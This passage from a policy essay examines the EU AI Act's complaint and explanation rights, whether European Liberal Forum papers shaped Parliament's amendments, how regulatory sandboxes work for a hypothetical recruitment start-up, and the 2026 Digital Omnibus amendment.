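| Assess the effect on the rule of law before deployment | Assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | Similar assessment, mainly for public bodies and private providers of public services |

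Articles 85 and 86 give people a right to complain and a right to an explanation, but neither article overturns a decision. Suppose a city refuses someone's claim for housing benefit because a high-risk system has marked it as suspicious. Under Article 86, the claimant can ask the city for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. Under Article 85, the claimant can complain to the market surveillance authority that the system breaks the Act, and the authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision. The claimant still needs national administrative law to reverse the refusal, though an explanation should make an appeal easier to argue.

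The right to an explanation is also limited to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply to systems used in critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it. Shoup wants people to be able to appeal AI-based decisions, and cites a Dutch benefit-fraud detection system that denied money to rightful claimants. Jan asks for much the same thing, and the Act provides some of it.

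### Did the paper influence the lawmakers?

Policy Paper 10 was better timed to influence the bill than any other known ELF text on it. It came out two months before the rapporteurs' draft, while Hahn sat on ELF's board, and that draft contained a right to complain. Jan had also been an intern with ALDE in the European Parliament, according to the paper's note about him. The internship is evidence of earlier contact with parliamentary liberals, but nothing shows that a negotiator read the paper.

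The sources of its proposals are a bigger difficulty. Jan took the right of redress and the complaints mechanism, with acknowledgement, from Nathalie Smuha and colleagues' August 2021 response to the Commission's proposal. The impact assessment came from another article by Smuha. A lawmaker could have found these ideas in the originals six months before ELF published them. Data protection law, which already let people complain to a national authority, was also an obvious model.

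Campaigners were also asking Parliament to do more for people affected by AI. Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022) refers to a statement signed by 123 organisations in November 2021, which made nine recommendations for an Act centred on people and their fundamental rights. EDRi criticised the rapporteurs' draft for offering a way to complain but no right to an explanation. If the rapporteurs were working from Jan's paper, they left out the duty to give reasons, which was central to his argument.

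Parliament later included that right in its position, and Melchior, a liberal lawmaker, claims some of the credit. She says that the legal affairs committee's opinion, finished in September 2022, included rights to an explanation, to complain and to seek recourse, and that she fought for them as Renew's negotiator there. She does not mention ELF or explain where the idea came from. Her account is good evidence that she agreed with an ELF author and contributed to the result.

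Jan's influence would be easiest to detect in proposals that were more distinctively his. Parliament adopted neither his proposal to put tax systems on the high-risk list nor his emergency procedure that anyone could trigger. Article 85 lets companies complain, which fits his concern for small firms, but Parliament's own text had reserved that right for individuals. The national governments had already included companies in the position they adopted in December 2022, so the provision probably did not come through the liberals in Parliament. The only direct link on paper between Jan's text and Renew is a footnote in which Jan cites the group's 2020 position paper.

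## Regulatory sandboxes, innovation and the cost of compliance

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a new product for a limited time while a regulator supervises and advises. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Studies it cites suggest that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. But the World Bank has warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

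In some regulatory sandboxes, the usual rules do not apply. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in every field, and these may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The AI Act's sandboxes offer less freedom. Participants must still work towards full compliance, but they get help with it and some protection from fines.

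### A start-up in the sandbox

Articles 57 to 60 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, set out how this works. Suppose a start-up has built a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the company is unsure how much documentation and human oversight it needs before it can sell the tool.

A company that wants to test a hiring tool in a sandbox applies to the national authority, which must use fair and published criteria and answer within three months. Start-ups take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The company and the authority agree on a plan that sets out what they will test, for how long and with which safeguards. They might run the tool on old applications and compare how it ranks men and women with similar experience. Because CVs contain personal data, the data protection authority takes part too. Article 59 allows sandbox projects to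 reuse personal data collected for other purposes only if they serve public interests such as health or energy. A commercial hiring tool would probably not qualify.

During the tests the authority advises the company and looks for risks. It might find that the tool marks down anyone with an employment gap, which would hurt parents who had taken leave. The company would have to correct this. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains.

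When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report covering the activities, the results and what the participants learned, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The company can use the report as evidence that it complies, and regulators must take it "positively into account", but it is not a certificate. Providers of recruitment tools normally assess their own compliance without an outside certifier, so the report would mainly help this start-up if a regulator or a cautious customer asked questions later.

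A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with the lower amount as the limit for a small business. Authorities may not impose such fines on a sandbox participant who keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. But the same paragraph of Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, leaves participants liable for any damage their experiments cause to others. For example, an applicant whom an AI tool unlawfully rejected during a live trial could still sue.

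The start-up could also test its tool with a real employer without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60, it must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, and the plan generally counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last six months and be extended once by another six months. Applicants must give informed consent, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's output. This route may be quicker, but it provides neither an exit report nor the sandbox's protection from fines. It also depends on the consent of applicants, who may be afraid to refuse because they want the job.

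### From an option to a duty

The Commission's 2021 proposal allowed member states to set up sandboxes but did not require them to. Parliament made them compulsory in June 2023 and offered participants more than the final Act does.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must each country take part in a sandbox? | No | Yes, alone or with other countries | Yes, alone or with other countries |
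| Protection from fines under the Act | None | Yes, for those who follow the plan and guidance in good faith | Yes, on the same condition |
| Liability for harm to others | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Value of a successful exit | No special status | System presumed to meet the requirements tested | Authorities take the exit report into account |

Parliament's presumption of conformity would have helped the start-up, because a regulator who doubted the tool would have had to rebut the presumption. It also carried a risk, since a lenient authority in one country could have let a poor system into the whole single market. Marcelin sees a similar danger in the final scheme, where developers may seek out the least strict sandbox.

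It is uncertain which member first proposed the duty. Tudorache, Benifei and Hahn share responsibility for it as negotiators, but the idea of sandboxes did not originate with the liberals. Parliament had called for them in several resolutions since 2019, before Renew published its 2020 position paper and before any known ELF text on the subject.

Member states have been slow to set up regulatory sandboxes. In August 2025 the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern found only one in operation, in Spain. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had announced one, and 16 had not disclosed any plans. These figures, as Marcelin gives them, add up to 26 of the 27 member states. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to publish guidelines in December 2025. More countries may have opened sandboxes since Ahern's count, but there does not seem to be a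 newer one.

Countries originally had to open their sandboxes by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment to the Act, moved that deadline to 2 August 2027, as Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) records. Under the old timetable, the duties for systems such as recruitment tools were due to start on the same day as the sandbox deadline, so a sandbox opened that day would have been too late to help anyone prepare. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, four months after the new sandbox deadline. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer an application, the applicant will have about one month to prepare in it.

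### What ELF wanted in 2021

The *Liberal White Book* has a chapter on digitalisation by Flóra Szigeti, a legal and policy adviser. It appears to predate the Commission's proposal, because Szigeti consulted its online sources in late 2020. She asks for a "proportionate and measured" approach to AI that does not hold back technology, and wants the same rules to apply to every system on the EU market, wherever it comes from. She argues that legislators should understand a problem before they regulate, or they may burden start-ups with blanket rules. The chapter does not mention sandboxes.

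It does provide another documented link to the negotiations, because Hahn, a future negotiator of the Act, put her name to an ELF text that touched on AI regulation. Nestoras and colleagues, who edited the book, name her as the chapter's "patron" and as first vice-president of ELF's board. In a short statement there, she calls for an "innovation-friendly" approach and describes civil liberties as "not negotiable". However, she was endorsing views she already held or was happy to share, and the text is too general to have supplied an amendment.

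Erich Prem's *A Creative European Approach to Digital Intelligence*, published with the Austrian liberal think tank NEOS Lab, is more specific. Prem argues that AI development is experimental. Developers often learn how a model behaves only once they have built and tested it, and two models trained on similar data can turn out quite differently. A law that makes developers master complex rules before they try out an idea will therefore stop some good ideas early. He also expects AI to become an ordinary part of programming, in which case a law on AI will affect much of the software industry.

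Prem wants regulators to leave research and development largely free and apply their rules to products on the market. He would tolerate bias in an early research system if the researchers identify it. He asks the EU to consider the cost of compliance for developers, and asks member states for "simple and light-weight regulatory sandboxes" that many kinds of participants can join easily.

The final Act matches Prem's position on several points. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and it gives small companies free access to sandboxes. But he wrote the paper after the Commission had proposed sandboxes, and he cites that proposal. His paper could have encouraged Parliament to make them simpler or cheaper to join, but nothing shows that it did. Universities and software companies also had obvious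 reasons to want the research exemption.

Shoup's chapter in ELF's 2024 volume with Zavod 14 adds little on this subject beyond Charanzová's wish for both innovation and safety, which almost any negotiator could have shared.

### Two liberal judgements on the finished law

By 2025, ELF was publishing much sharper criticism. In the foreword to *Designing Europe's Future*, Hahn writes that "fear and regulation" have dominated Europe's debates about AI for too long. She wants to cut red tape, improve access to capital and stop "overburdening" innovators with complex compliance. She does not mention sandboxes or name the AI Act, which she had helped to negotiate. As is normal in a one-page foreword, she gives no figures and leaves the argument to the chapters.

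In the introduction, Maartje Schulz, ELF's policy and research manager, credits the Act with "admirable intentions" but says that it has brought unclear rules and heavy reporting burdens, which can put off investors. After a study trip to the United States, she wishes Europe had more of the American appetite for risk and experimentation, though she also wants guardrails. She does not mention sandboxes, although she praises experimentation.

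Gian Marco Bovenzi, a data risk specialist at the consultancy Deloitte, provides most of the study's evidence against the Act. He counts 68 definitions, 517 uses of "provider" or "providers" and 228 of "obligation" or "obligations". These counts show that the law is long and technical, but they do not measure the cost of compliance, since a precise definition can make a law longer but cheaper to follow.

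Bovenzi's example of a company that licenses an AI tool and then fine-tunes it (trains it further for its own purposes) is more persuasive. The company might count as a deployer, which uses a system, or as a provider, which develops one and has far more duties. Article 25 sets out when a deployer becomes a provider, and Bovenzi reads it as covering only high-risk systems. But he reports that the Commission's online compliance checker also reclassifies companies in other cases. If the checker and the law seem to conflict, a small company may well have to pay a lawyer.

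The problem is worse in some cases than in others. An employer who adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants would fairly clearly become a provider, because Article 25 covers anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Bovenzi accepts that the bans and the high-risk category may be justified, and objects mainly to the treatment of general-purpose AI. He does not discuss sandboxes, although they are supposed to provide a regulator's advice on such questions.

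Of these four contributors, only Antonios Nestoras, a senior fellow at ELF, discusses sandboxes. (Claudia del Pozo mentions them in passing, in a chapter on Latin America.) He wants "evaluation and compliance sandboxes" where developers can check a system against EU standards without delaying its adoption, but does not connect them there with the sandboxes the Act already required. His proposed sandboxes are part of a larger programme of public computing power, shared datasets and audited models. Nestoras also proposes an AI ombudsman and an AI safety agency, so he wants new public institutions as well as faster adoption.

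Nestoras reports that Europe attracted less than 7% of global private investment in AI in 2024. Europe's shortage of capital and computing power, which he emphasises, seems a more direct explanation than the Act, whose high-risk duties had not begun to apply. Fear of future rules may still have deterred some investors.

The study also contains an openly labelled "industry note" by a manager at InterDigital, one of ELF's corporate partners in 2023. The note is mostly about the company's research partnership in Brittany. It presents the Act as part of Europe's ambition to build its own AI industry, a more favourable view than Bovenzi's.

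Tudorache disagrees with the study's diagnosis, and in interviews as recent as May 2026 he has denied that rules and innovation conflict. The Act's structure gives him a reasonable argument. If his earlier estimate that the Act leaves most AI alone is about right, most developers have no high-risk paperwork to complete, and compliance costs fall mainly on uses where a mistake could deprive someone of a job or a school place.

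That estimate does not answer Bovenzi, though. A company still has to find out which group its product belongs to, and unclear rules make this expensive even when it turns out to have no duties. The estimate also offers little reassurance to the recruitment start-up, which is in the regulated minority. Neither side's evidence includes reliable figures on what companies spend on classification and compliance, which would help to settle the disagreement.

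### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish independent who sits with Renew Europe, was one of Parliament's rapporteurs for the amendment, so a member of the liberal group again helped lead the negotiations. As an independent, he has no national party to connect him formally to the ALDE Party or to ELF. He shared responsibility for Parliament's text, but that does not show which changes were his.

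Parliament adopted the amendment in June 2026 and the Council gave final approval the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the duties for recruitment tools and similar systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028. It also simplified obligations for smaller organisations and banned AI uses that produce non-consensual intimate deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, according to the research project ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

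The Omnibus also gave more companies access to sandboxes and extended the rules on real-world testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. The Commission had asked for power to run its own EU-level sandbox. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists new sandboxes among the results, along with stronger enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

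Hahn and Schulz could welcome the extra time and the lighter duties for small companies. The new bans go beyond what the study asked for but hardly contradict it, since its editors accept that guardrails are necessary. The editors' main request was for predictable rules and proportionate enforcement, which they wrote that companies need in addition to simplification. The Omnibus did not create the ombudsman or the safety agency that they and Nestoras had proposed.

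The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and she thinks they have mostly given Brussels more time.

ELF's study is unlikely to have prompted the amendment. It cites sources from as late as September 2025, so it came out at most about two months before the Commission's proposal, and Hahn's foreword already welcomed a "recent shift" in EU policy. The study could still have reached members of Parliament before they voted, but a simpler explanation for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines, in April and then August 2025, for the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, which is the sort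 of certainty Bovenzi finds missing.

By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of these standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If they finish too late for companies to use them, the recruitment start-up will face much the same uncertainty in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.
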